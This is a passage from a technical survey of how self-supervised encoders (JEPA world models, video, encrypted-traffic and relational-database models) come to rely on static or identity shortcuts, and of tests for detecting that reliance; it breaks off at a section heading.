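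A fixed background adds nothing to either term. If a representation holds ten bits, ten bits of background predict all ten bits of their own future, and no other choice can do better. Levy and colleagues use this to explain an experiment in the Enigma Team's 2026 post "The obsessed encoder". A small pattern added to the observations filled most of the representation when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but was left out when it changed at every observation. Even a small pattern has many fine details, and when it is fixed, each detail perfectly predicts its own future value, so the pattern can fill the available capacity.

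Levy and colleagues tested the theory's other predictions on collages of CIFAR-10 photographs, using JEPAs with SIGReg and only three numbers per representation, so that features had to compete:

- A light that changed at random determined, with adjustable reliability, which of two photographs would be replaced next. The more reliable it was, the more accurately a probe could read it, although its own future stayed unpredictable throughout.
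- In a collage with two pairs of photographs, each photograph could be copied to its partner's place in the next frame. Making the copying more reliable in one pair improved the representation of that pair and worsened that of the other, whose behaviour had not changed.
- When they enlarged one group from 2 to 16 photographs while keeping the average copying rate the same, the encoder represented that group less and less well. At 16, it represented the rival pair better in all three runs.

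Training the encoder to reconstruct one photograph also improved its representation of that photograph's partner, though each result comes from a single run. Giving the predictor one photograph as extra input usually helped the partner too, but it had opposite effects on the two members of the other pair, which the theory does not explain.

None of these tests includes a fixed background, so the explanation of that case relies on the theory and earlier experiments. The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the representations match the regulariser's target distribution exactly, and that prediction errors are Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Without the Gaussian assumption, minimising the loss maximises only a lower bound on the predictive information.

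### The Pong score and the ball

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) built simple video games to see which features world models keep. In their version of Pong, the agent moves two bats to hit a fast ball while a scoreboard changes slowly. The table gives the error of a powerful nonlinear probe, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
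|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, tuned for this game | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics (SMWM) | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With its default settings, LeWM encoded the score almost perfectly, but during training it lost information about the ball and the bats that a probe could read from an untrained network. In a second game, in which a dinosaur jumps over cactuses, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps but was back at 1 by step 20,000. This loss of information was not visible in the training loss.

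Levy and colleagues attribute the Pong result to the time step. The score hardly changes from one frame to the next, so its current value almost determines its next one, while the ball's position can change a great deal. Their theory also assumes a shortage of capacity, which is hard to see here because six numbers describe the positions and score, and the representation has 192. Tuning recovered most of the lost information in Pong without enlarging the representation, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. However, tuning did not fix the problem in a golf game with a wood-textured background, where LeWM encoded the wood and lost the ball and both kinds of moving obstacle.

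### Inverse dynamics as a remedy

Inverse dynamics works against collapse because a background contains no information about what the agent just did. The training adds a small network $I$ that predicts the action from two consecutive representations, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idm}}=\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{d_a}\bigl\lVert I(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $d_a$ is the number of values that describe an action. If $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ reveal only which episode this is, the best $I$ can do is to guess that episode's average action. With actions scaled to a variance of 1 and unrelated to the episode, the loss cannot fall below 1. Zhang and colleagues gave the term a weight of 50 in the comparison above, so collapse would have cost 50, and no amount of extra data or larger batches would lower that cost.

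The inverse dynamics term did not replace SIGReg on DROID. Without SIGReg, representations shrank to between 1 and 14 effective dimensions out of 384, whatever the term's weight. With SIGReg alone, they kept many dimensions, but planning with them worked little better than keeping the arm still, so Zhang and colleagues needed both. They also stacked several JEPAs so that the higher ones predict further ahead, the kind of hierarchy that Sobal and colleagues had suggested for capturing fast and slow features together. On DROID, they still applied inverse dynamics at both levels.

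Karmann and colleagues tested planning on four simulated control tasks after replacing the plain backgrounds with a wood texture, cropped differently for each episode. Over 25 steps, LeWM succeeded in 20.4 percent of trials on average, and adding inverse dynamics raised this to 77.2 percent. Over 50 steps, the figures were 11.8 and 59.3 percent.

The main weakness of inverse dynamics is that it preserves information only about what the actions affect. In the three-dot experiment it lost the stationary dot, and in Pong it kept the bats but lost the ball and the score. It also needs a record of actions, which ordinary video does not include, and a payments log has no obvious equivalent.

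MotionJEPA replaces the action with the difference between two consecutive images. One network encodes the difference image, and another predicts that encoding from the representations of the two frames. Subtracting one frame from the next removes a fixed background, so the background cannot help with this task, whereas the ball can. This method succeeded in 81.8 percent of the 25-step trials, and in 86.4 percent when combined with inverse dynamics. Without inverse dynamics, removing SIGReg from the frame representations lowered the success rate to 65.4 percent. The difference image still contains any unpredictable movement, such as flickering light, and the tests with wood textures did not cover this.

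Other papers apply inverse dynamics differently. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) also requires the action to be readable from the predicted representation, so that the predictor cannot store it in a form the encoder never uses. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses the inverse dynamics loss to divide the representation into a part the agent can control and a part it cannot. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) instead trains the encoder to ignore visual differences that do not affect how the scene responds to actions.

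### How far video encoders rely on static content

In natural video, the evidence for a background shortcut is less direct, because researchers cannot switch the background on and off so cleanly. In *Dual Contrastive Learning for Spatio-temporal Representation*, Ding, Qian and Xiong (2022) replaced one of the two clips in each positive pair with a single repeated frame during contrastive pretraining, and the downstream score barely fell, from 48.9 to 48.1 percent. This suggests that matching two clips taught the encoder little more than matching a clip to a still, though the downstream test may not have required much knowledge of motion. Remedies include pasting moving figures onto new backgrounds and, in Ding and colleagues' method, matching each clip separately to a still frame and to frame differences.

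Networks trained without a contrastive objective can also rely on static content. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) examined networks trained with labels to recognise actions. They made "static" pairs by shuffling the frames of a video, which preserves appearance and destroys motion, and "dynamic" pairs by rendering one video in two artistic styles. They then measured how similarly each network's internal units responded to the two videos in a pair. In the final layers, every single-stream network except one designed for high frame rates relied mainly on static content. Several networks built to process space and time together had about as many dynamic units as one that used only two-dimensional filters.

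The percentages from this method are relative, so the ranking of networks is more informative than the numbers themselves. The formula divides the units among static, dynamic and identical pairs and never gives any of them a zero share. A layer with perfect agreement on static pairs and none on dynamic pairs would still count as about 15 percent dynamic.

Kowal and colleagues also found that Diving48, a set of diving videos that researchers had considered a test of motion, favours static content. Something-Something-v2, which shows people handling everyday objects, was a better test. *TT-VidT* (2026) reports similar differences between datasets, using an image encoder given one frame per video. A single frame accounted for much of the recognition accuracy on HMDB51, one of the benchmarks Ding and colleagues used to evaluate their method. On another dataset, IARD, the results depended mainly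 on who the actor was.

Training on video clearly improves accuracy on tests that require motion. *LeVJEPA* (2026) compared a video encoder trained without negatives with an image encoder trained on single frames from the same videos, using the same amount of computation. The video encoder reached 30.4 percent accuracy on Something-Something-v2, against 16.9 percent for the image encoder. It was only 3.1 points behind the image encoder at recognising objects in photographs.

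*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) used linear probes to test whether frozen encoders represent a clip's playback direction (forwards or backwards) and speed.

| Encoder | Pretraining task | Direction of time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Match images with captions | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| ViCLIP | Match videos with captions (contrastive) | 56.9% | 70.3% |
| VideoMAE | Fill in hidden pixels | 65.1% | 76.8% |
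| V-JEPA | Predict representations of hidden parts | 80.8% | 81.2% |

Chance accuracy for identifying the direction of time is 50 percent. The contrastive video encoder scored only slightly above that, and below an encoder trained on still images. A caption rarely depends on whether a clip runs forward or backward, which may explain the low score better than the contrastive loss does. The encoders also differ in their training data. All four scored above 95 percent on a third probe, which tested the direction in which an object moves, but the object's position in the first frames was enough to determine the answer.

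*SemanticMoments* (2026) argues that both contrastive and masked training make static appearance the easiest way to reduce the loss. V-JEPA's scores show that masked training can still produce an encoder that represents a good deal about time. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found further evidence of this by altering the videos given to already trained encoders and probes. Replacing each video with one repeated frame lowered V-JEPA's score by up to 84.4 points, and shuffling the frames lowered the score of LTX-Video, another video model, by up to 49.2 points. These drops may partly reflect the fact that the probes had not been trained on frozen or shuffled videos. Such checks also require someone to decide in advance what to alter, whereas *TRoVe* (2025) automates the search for static features that cause errors.

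## Identifiers stored as data fields in network traffic and databases

Many identifiers in network traffic and databases have their own fields, which an engineer can blank out, so they should be easier to remove than identifiers in video. Experiments on encrypted traffic show that blanking out a field often isn't enough, because many fields reveal the same connection and a model can use those that remain. Most of the traffic models in these experiments were trained with masked prediction rather than contrastive learning, so the results are stronger evidence about identifiers in general than about InfoNCE.

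### How a packet reveals its connection

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has headers, which are used to route it through the network, and a payload, which holds the data and is now usually encrypted. The packets of one connection form a flow, which is the entity here. Five header fields, together called the 5-tuple, define a flow: the two IP addresses, the two port numbers (which identify a program on each machine) and the transport protocol. These fields are explicit identifiers because they stay the same throughout the flow, except that the two addresses and the two ports swap places when the direction changes.

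Other fields change only slightly from packet to packet. TCP, the transport protocol behind much web traffic, tracks the bytes it sends with a 32-bit sequence number that starts at a random value. Sending a megabyte advances this number by only about one four-thousandth of its range, so the leading digits hardly change. The acknowledgement number does the same for data coming back. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) points out that these two numbers place all packets of a flow close together in a space of about 64 bits, and that TCP timestamps group packets in a similar way. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of traffic classifiers, also lists the IP identification field, a packet counter that also starts at a random value, and the header checksum, which depends partly on that counter.

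Zhao and colleagues call these implicit flow identifiers. Unlike a voice or a background, they are recorded fields, so an engineer who realises that they identify the flow can mask them. None of the studies that Wickramasinghe and colleagues surveyed had masked them. A payments log would have the same problem if every account numbered its receipts consecutively from a random start. Even with the account number deleted, a model could use the receipt numbers to link payments from the same account.

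### Pretrained traffic models under two kinds of split

Zhao and colleagues tested six pretrained encoders on several tasks, the hardest of which was to tell from a single packet which of 120 websites it belonged to. None of the six had learned contrastively:

- YaTC, NetMamba and netFound used masked prediction, filling in hidden parts of packets.
- ET-BERT combined masked prediction with a second task, deciding whether two pieces of traffic came from the same burst, a run of consecutive packets in one flow.
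- TrafficFormer did the same with a harder second task, which also asks for the packets' direction and order.
- Pcap-Encoder, which Zhao and colleagues built themselves, learned to reconstruct packets and then to answer questions about their headers, such as what the destination address is.

The same-origin tasks of ET-BERT and TrafficFormer also reward an encoder for recognising the flow, though their losses are not contrastive. The encoder could recognise the flow from its sequence numbers.

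Earlier studies had mostly split the packets at random, which leaks labels because packets from the same flow end up in both the training and test sets. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a split that keeps all packets from a flow in the same set. Under each split, they trained a classifier on the frozen encoder and also fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives accuracy on the 120 websites.

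| Encoder | Packets split, fine-tuned | Flows split, fine-tuned | Packets split, frozen | Flows split, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 85.7% | 71.0% |

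The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues balanced the flow split's training set by discarding data from common classes. But that alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 69 points. ET-BERT also reached 97.1 percent on the packet split when they replaced its pretrained weights with random ones, so it could learn the shortcut during fine-tuning, without pretraining.

The frozen columns are more direct evidence about pretraining. If an encoder had stored flow identity in an accessible form, a classifier trained on the packet split could have looked up each test packet's flow and repeated its label. ET-BERT's score of 17.5 percent suggests that its representation held little accessible information about flow identity. TrafficFormer has the widest gap between the two frozen columns, at 24 points, which would fit a pretraining task involving flows. But ET-BERT had a similar task and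 a gap of only 7 points, and nobody probed the encoders for flow identity. These results therefore mostly concern leakage between training and test data, which the models exploited during fine-tuning.

The models were still of some use. Several were built to read whole flows, and Zhao and colleagues had to feed these the same packet several times. On flow classification, with no flow in both the training and test sets, the five older encoders scored between 55 and 91 percent after fine-tuning and between 17 and 46 percent when frozen.

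### Removing one identifier leaves the others

Zhao and colleagues then kept the packet split but randomised the implicit identifiers (sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps) in the test data, from which ET-BERT's usual preparation had already dropped the IP header. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 97.4 to 19.5 percent. When they retrained the model on data randomised in the same way, its score recovered to 52.2 percent, still well above its 28.0 percent on the flow split, and they conclude that some leakage remained.

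A random forest, a much simpler model that used individual header fields, showed how easily one identifier can replace another. With IP addresses, it reached 98.9 percent on the packet split, relying mainly on parts of the addresses. Without them, it still reached 92.6 percent, and its most important fields now included the acknowledgement number, sequence number, checksum and IP identification field.

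Wickramasinghe and colleagues took this further in 348 experiments on ET-BERT and YaTC. They used ten classes from each of two datasets, prepared the traffic in twelve ways and retrained the model after every change. Randomising the hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports lowered ET-BERT's average accuracy from 96 to 51 percent and YaTC's from 90 to 62 percent. They then randomised other groups of fields as well as these. The table shows accuracy on single packets from CSTNET-TLS1.3, the dataset used in the 120-website task.

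| Fields randomised | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| Addresses and ports | 97% | 90% |
| Also IP identification, checksum, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 96% | 86% |
| Instead, also timestamps and window size | 94% | 86% |
| All of the above | 83% | 69% |

Removing either of the two extra groups alone lowered YaTC's score by 4 points, but removing both lowered it by 21. The model could use either group in place of the other, so removing them one at a time made its reliance on each look small. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate information, since the window size (how much data a machine is ready to receive) can depend on more than the session. The effect was much weaker on the other dataset, where removing both groups lowered YaTC's score by 9 points and removing them separately lowered it by 5 and 2.

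Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of redundancy in *Shortcut in Generalization*, using a linear classifier on packets from ISCXVPN, a collection of traffic from common applications. They scored each field by macro-F1, an average over classes that weights rare and common ones equally. With only the destination port, the classifier scored 48 points higher when packets were split at random than when each flow's packets were kept together. Yet removing the port from the full set of fields and retraining lowered the score by only 0.1 points. The port revealed a lot about the flow, but the classifier didn't need it when it had the other fields.

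They also caution against judging a field's importance by the performance drop from changing it only in the test data. Zeroing IP addresses only at test time cut YaTC's macro-F1 on a malware dataset from 99.4 to 88.4, but the model scored 99.5 after training on zeroed addresses, so much of the drop had come from the unfamiliar input. On the website data, ET-BERT fell from 82.4 to 4.3, and training on zeroed addresses brought it back only to 35.3. The remaining loss could mean that the addresses had carried most of the useful information, or that zeroed packets no longer suited the pretrained encoder.

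YaTC may still have been using identity despite its full recovery. On the same malware data, it scored 99.1 when flows were split at random but 75.2 when no computer opened connections in both the training and test sets.

### Identifiers that many flows share

That last result involves machines rather than individual flows. An IP address identifies a machine, which may take part in thousands of flows, so it can still link training and test data when each flow is kept entirely in one set or the other. That split does make sequence numbers useless as a shortcut, because each identifies only one flow.

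Pcap-Encoder depended heavily on IP addresses. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the only model with a meaningful representation, and it did by far the best with a frozen encoder. But when they removed IP addresses from its input, its macro-F1 on the 120 websites fell from 63.7 to 13.0, even though they had split the data by flow. Its pretraining had included questions about addresses, so it had learned to read them by design. That can be legitimate, because a server's address is good evidence of which website someone is visiting until the site moves to another server. Zhao and colleagues treat keeping or hiding addresses as a design choice.

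Two studies from late 2026 measured the effect in fine-tuned models. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, found that many 5-tuples in the common datasets occur with only one application. On website flows, with no flow in both the training and test sets, keeping the 5-tuple raised ET-BERT's macro-F1 from 60.0 to 85.2 and YaTC's from 74.4 to 92.9. Yu and colleagues varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both training and test data. Increasing that share from 0 to 100% raised ET-BERT's accuracy by 32 points. With addresses and ports masked, the gain was still about 8 points, so something else in the packets still linked traffic from the same source.

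Each split removes only some of these links, so *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) separates the data by session, time and server as well as by flow. *ProtoTab* (2026) summarizes earlier reassessments, in which the accuracy of representative models fell by more than 20 points after controlling for identifying fields and for packets from the same flow appearing in both the training and test data.

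### What pretraining can learn from encrypted traffic

Without the identifiers, a model may have little left to learn from masked prediction, because good encryption makes the payload look random. Liu and colleagues measured how much information one byte gives about another a few places later. They found almost none in the encrypted parts and some in the visible protocol fields, mostly between adjacent bytes. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues gave ET-BERT only encrypted payload, it scored between 9 and 14 percent on ten classes, about the same as guessing.

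ET-BERT's masked task also has a shortcut unrelated to identity. Its input units are overlapping pairs of bytes, so the bytes a, b, c, d become ab, bc and cd. If the task hides bc, b is still visible in ab and c in cd. Liu and colleagues built ByteBERT, which hides single bytes. With a frozen encoder, it raised macro-F1 on the website flows from 11.5 to 48.9.

They also built AlignTraffic, which adds a contrastive loss. It passes the same unaltered flow through two encoders, ByteBERT and a second network pretrained to predict the next byte. The two vectors form the positive pair, and other flows supply the negatives. Training keeps the masked prediction task and adds another in which the model tells matching pairs from difficult mismatched ones. The table gives macro-F1 on the website flows with a frozen encoder.

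| Training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| ByteBERT alone (masked) | 48.9 |
| Second encoder alone (next byte) | 58.8 |
| AlignTraffic, all tasks | 64.2 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 53.9 |
| Without both matching tasks | 46.9 |
| Without masked prediction | 30.0 |

The contrastive loss helped when combined with masked prediction, but without masked prediction the model did worse than either encoder alone. An identity shortcut would explain this well. Both encoders read the same bytes, and encrypted bytes are meaningless but practically unique to a flow, much like the random integers that Chen and colleagues added to images. Masking the 5-tuple would not remove these bytes. However, Liu and colleagues did not examine which features the matching relied on, so this explanation is an inference.

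The fine-tuned model's accuracy depended mostly on the payload of one packet. Shuffling the payload bytes of the first packet, which contains the server's unencrypted part of the handshake, lowered accuracy from 90.4 to 61.1 percent. Shuffling those of the other four packets lowered it only to 89.0 percent. A server's handshake settings may vary little between connections, so the model could have recognised many websites without using information about how the exchange developed.

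*Pruned Traffic Trees* (2026) is closer to the basic contrastive method. It uses two slightly altered versions of a flow as the positive pair and takes all negatives from other flows, so its model could learn the identity shortcut if the alterations leave any identifier intact.

### FlowCLIP: domain names as partners

*FlowCLIP* (Choi, 2026) changes both the traffic encoder's input and the positive paired with it. The encoder receives only the sizes, directions and timing of a flow's first 30 packets, with no addresses, ports, sequence numbers or payload. Each flow's positive is the domain name of its server, such as mail.google.com, which a second encoder turns into a vector. Training uses InfoNCE from flow to name and from name to flow, with 1,024 pairs in a batch.

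Many flows share one domain name, so a feature unique to one connection doesn't help the encoder find a flow's partner. The encoder has to learn what flows to the same service have in common. Here the domain is the entity, and the goal is to recognise it.

Choi pretrained an encoder on one week of traffic from an internet provider and tested it on the next three weeks. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder chose among 1,915 classes of domain names. The nearest-neighbour baseline gives each flow the label of the most similar flow in the first week.

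| Test week | FlowCLIP, accuracy | Nearest neighbour, accuracy | FlowCLIP, macro-F1 | Nearest neighbour, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.4% | 71.2% | 44.9 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 40.4 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 69.6% | 68.2% | 39.2 | 25.1 |

FlowCLIP's accuracy advantage almost disappeared after a week, although the model remained much better on rare domains. A network of the same design trained directly on the labels had similar accuracy and a higher macro-F1 (51.0 in the second week). The test labels are simplified versions of the domain names used as contrastive partners in pretraining, so the pretraining was close to supervised training for this task.

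A second dataset, with five Google services as classes, is a better test of transfer. On traffic from human users, the pretrained encoder reached a weighted F1 score of 81.9, compared with 71.2 for a network trained from scratch. On traffic from scripts, the pretrained encoder did slightly worse, scoring 91.9 compared with 94.9. Choi did not shuffle the packets or remove their timing, so it is unclear how much the encoder represents the order of events and how much it relies on typical packet sizes.

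### Relational databases

A relational database stores information in several tables whose rows refer to each other. For example, each payment may refer to a customer. In *Flaky Performances when Pretraining on Relational Databases*, Liu, Vazquez and colleagues (2022) turned three such databases into graphs, with rows as nodes and references as links. They extracted the part of the graph around each row they wanted to classify. A graph neural network then repeatedly updated each node's vector by mixing in the vectors of linked nodes.

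They compared two contrastive tasks with a masked one. InfoGraph, an existing method, matches a node to the graph it came from, with nodes from other graphs as negatives. InfoNode, their own method, also matches a node's final vector to its initial one. In the masked task, the researchers replaced some values with values from other rows, and the network restores the originals. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for a linear probe using all the labels and the stronger of two networks. Guessing would score 50.

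| Pretraining | Acquire | Home Credit | KDD Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 61.7 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| InfoGraph (contrastive) | 55.0 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| InfoNode (contrastive) | 51.6 | 55.8 | 53.1 |
| Masked | 66.3 | 67.4 | 69.1 |
| Masked and InfoNode | 66.6 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

Both contrastive tasks left the encoder worse than an untrained one on every database. The differences were smaller and less consistent with the weaker network, and fine-tuning the whole network also made them less visible.

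Liu, Vazquez and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the repeated mixing can make nodes hard to tell apart, which conflicts with contrastive training. They designed InfoNode to counter this by making each node "remember about itself". On its own, InfoNode did no better overall than InfoGraph, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

The second concerns what they call mutual noise, which is information that two entries share but that is unrelated to the label. Suppose a table has three columns, of which only the first predicts the label, and the second and third are strongly related. Without labels, the relation between the second and third appears to be the most useful thing to learn, and a better model will learn it more thoroughly. If the label is fraud, an account number that appears in two windows is an extreme case of mutual noise.

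They stress that they have not established a cause, and they did not test for identifiers. The conversion to graphs had already turned reference columns, such as customer numbers, into links, so the encoder could not use them as values. If identity was still the problem, the encoder must have recognised each graph from something else, such as the combination of ordinary values that its nodes had collected from their neighbours.

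### Repeated facts in temporal knowledge graphs

A temporal knowledge graph stores dated facts, such as Obama's visit to the Netherlands in 2014. Models train on some of these facts and predict missing or future ones. This is supervised prediction rather than contrastive pretraining, but here too a model can rely on which entities are involved instead of learning how things change over time.

Pan, Nayyeri and colleagues (2023), in *Do Temporal Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Learn or Memorize Shortcuts?*, showed that a simple rule, with no deep learning, matched the best trained models on ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15, two widely used collections of political events. They attribute this to leakage from the test set. *Leveraging Static Models for Link Prediction in Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (2021) had already reported that almost half of the test facts in ICEWS14 also appear in the training set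 when dates are removed. For example, visits by Obama to the Netherlands in 2014 and 2018 become the same fact. Splitting the data by dated fact leaves the same people, places and relations in both sets.

Removing exact leakage does not make dates necessary for good predictions. *Towards Better Evolution Modeling for Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) scored possible facts by counting how often their parts had occurred together, without using time. This came within about 23 percent of the best supervised models on average, and within 15 percent on GDELT, a collection of events from news reports. Repetition in the data can reflect real behavior, since states and politicians tend to repeat themselves. *History repeats Itself* (2024) proposes a recurrence rule that needs no training as a baseline that forecasting models should beat. If a trained model only matches this baseline, its score is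 not evidence that it has learned anything beyond recurrence, though it may have.

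## How to detect that a representation relies on identity

When a trained model only matches a simple baseline, its score is not enough to tell what it has learned. Finding out requires testing both the data and the representation. Each test misses some cases, so a sound diagnosis combines several.

### Why a low pretraining loss is no evidence either way

A low loss is not enough to determine which information an encoder uses. On the payments log, an encoder's loss is close to zero whether it reads only the account number or also represents the order of purchases. An encoder without access to the account number might also get close to zero, using habit and timing to match windows.

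A high loss is just as ambiguous. An encoder that represents only temporal dynamics may match windows poorly because many customers behave alike. If the system scales its vectors to length one, the loss of an encoder that uses only the account number can level off at about 1 nat. Measuring the loss on new accounts does not help, since an encoder can also tell new customers apart by their home cities and habits.

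### Baselines that see only the identifier

The easiest test examines the data rather than the encoder. An engineer trains a small model on the same matching task but gives it only the static fields, such as the account number and city code. If the small model matches windows nearly as well as the full model, the data permit the shortcut.

This kind of test became popular in research on natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, and these still predicted many labels correctly. The classifiers could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns in them, for instance by adding a purpose to make a hypothesis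 neutral.

A good score from such a baseline does not prove that the full model uses the shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point in its title. A poor score does not prove that the data are free of shortcuts either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier given only the hypothesis reached 70.1 percent accuracy, against 88.3 percent for one given both sentences. Adding a single word of the premise raised the score to 74.6 percent, so the data contained further patterns that were not visible in the hypothesis alone. The paper also describes artificial data in which the two sentences revealed the label only when combined.

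In contrastive pretraining, identity helps only when the anchor and candidate are compared. Any window can be the positive for some anchor, so a baseline that saw only the candidates would do no better than guessing. The baseline therefore needs the static fields of both windows. Even then, it covers only the identifiers someone chose to include and would miss identity cues in a customer's habits.

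### Shuffling the order of events

To test for sensitivity to order, researchers shuffle the events within each sequence and measure how far a downstream score falls. A small fall suggests that the model treats the sequence as an unordered collection. Osin and colleagues shuffled test sequences for models trained with labels and found that the size of the fall also depends on the model's design. The table shows changes relative to the original accuracy for two of the datasets described earlier, Retail (predicting age group) and Pendulum (predicting air resistance).

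| Model | Retail, accuracy | Retail, change | Pendulum, accuracy | Pendulum, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 54.3% | −2.3% | 68.3% | −76.1% |
| Transformer | 53.6% | −0.1% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| ConvTran | 53.4% | −29.0% | 67.4% | −77.6% |
| Simple network on averaged events | 52.6% | 0.0% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

The Transformer solved the pendulum task, which requires information about motion, yet shuffling did not affect it. Each event kept its timestamp, the model's only marker of position, so the model could still recover the order. A shuffling test therefore also has to break the link between events and timestamps.

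The opposite error can occur when a model is sensitive to an order that the task does not require. ConvTran lost 29 percent on Retail, but the recurrent network had no significant loss when Osin and colleagues retrained it on shuffled purchases without timestamps. Retraining on shuffled data avoids this problem, but it tests whether order is useful for the task, not whether an existing encoder represents it.

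The order of events often isn't useful. *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) trained supervised Transformers on the events within blockchain transactions, in their true order and shuffled. Macro-F1 was 94.3 with the true order and 95.3 with shuffled events on one task, and 94.7 and 94.8 on the other. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) found that shuffling barely worsened forecasts on most banking datasets but made them much worse on Shakespeare's text. In the banking data, one category made up more than half of all events, which leaves little order to learn.

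A shuffling test also needs at least one target that depends on order. *MLEM* (2024) reports that shuffling had only a small effect on linear probes of pretrained encoders, and suggests that the encoders treat events as a bag of words. But the probes predicted attributes that stay constant over a sequence, such as age group, and the paper leaves changing attributes to future work. On the payments log, an engineer could create an order-dependent target by inserting a refusal followed by a new card in some windows and the same two events in reverse order in others.

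### A probe for identity beside a probe for dynamics

The next test uses two probes on the same frozen encoder. The first predicts which account a window came from, after training on each account's earlier windows and using later ones for evaluation. The second predicts something that changes within an account, such as the time until the next purchase. Its target should be the deviation from each account's own average, because some customers buy more often than others, and a representation of identity alone would otherwise score fairly well.

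The warning sign is a high identity score together with a dynamics score no better than an untrained network's. A high identity score alone is weak evidence. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined contrastive speech encoders trained with all negatives from the anchor's own speaker, so recognising the voice could not help to reject them. A linear probe on the largest encoder still identified the speaker from 40 options with 99.6 percent accuracy, and it identified the phone from 39 options with 74.8 percent accuracy.

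*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) proposes comparing the directions that the two probes use. Singh fine-tuned small language models to classify sentiment, a supervised task, on data where an artificial cue was tied to the sentiment label in 99 percent of examples. Singh then measured the absolute cosine between the weights of the sentiment probe and the cue probe. When the cue was capital letters, the final cosine for the Llama model was 0.28, and its accuracy was 51 points lower on text without the cue than on text with it. When the cue was a speaker label at the start of the text, the cosine was 0.007, although a probe could easily read the speaker label.

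Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction aligns with the task's. The speaker label fits this poorly, because Llama still lost 30 points without it even though its direction was nearly perpendicular to the task's. A third cue, word overlap between two sentences, was more closely aligned with the task but caused only half that loss. A nearly perpendicular direction therefore doesn't show that a cue is harmless.

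### Choosing among windows of one entity

A more direct test for contrastive models repeats the pretraining task with different candidates. The engineer takes an anchor window, the window that follows it and 15 other windows from the same account, and checks how often the encoder ranks the true successor first. An encoder that uses only the account number gives all 16 candidates the same score and is right 6.25 percent of the time. If an encoder scores this low but is almost always right when the other 15 windows come from different accounts, it matches by identity.

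A good score within accounts is harder to interpret, because overlapping windows share events, and adjacent windows share a date and perhaps a temporary address. Using windows that do not overlap, hiding the calendar date and including distractors from just before the anchor help rule out these cues. A score at chance may also mean that the account has no predictable dynamics, so the test needs a supervised model as a reference. For puzzles, researchers can compare distances between representations with the number of moves between states.

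Speech researchers use a related test called ABX, which checks whether an encoder places a recording of a three-sound sequence closer to another recording of the same sequence than to a recording of a slightly different sequence. When all three recordings come from one speaker, the encoder can't use the voice to find the match. In a harder version, the recording to be matched comes from a second speaker. The largest encoder tested by Liu and colleagues had an error rate of 3.4 percent within speakers and 4.1 percent across speakers, so it made only slightly more errors when the speaker changed. However, ABX tests short sounds, not how a sentence unfolds.

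### Swapping identifiers between sequences

Where an identifier is a separate field, an engineer can swap it between sequences. For example, the engineer can give a window from account 4417 the account number and city code of account 9051 and leave its purchases unchanged. If the encoder now places the window closest to those of account 9051, it relies on the swapped fields. If the window stays close to those of account 4417, the encoder relies on something in the purchases, which may be their order or just a stable habit, such as buying coffee.

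Swapping also creates combinations that never occur in the data, so part of any change may come from the unfamiliar input, as with the zeroed addresses in network traffic. Swapping only between accounts with similar activity reduces this problem. For implicit identifiers, the engineer has to alter the signal itself, for example by pasting a person onto a new background, and this may damage other information.

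### Tracing similarity back to the input

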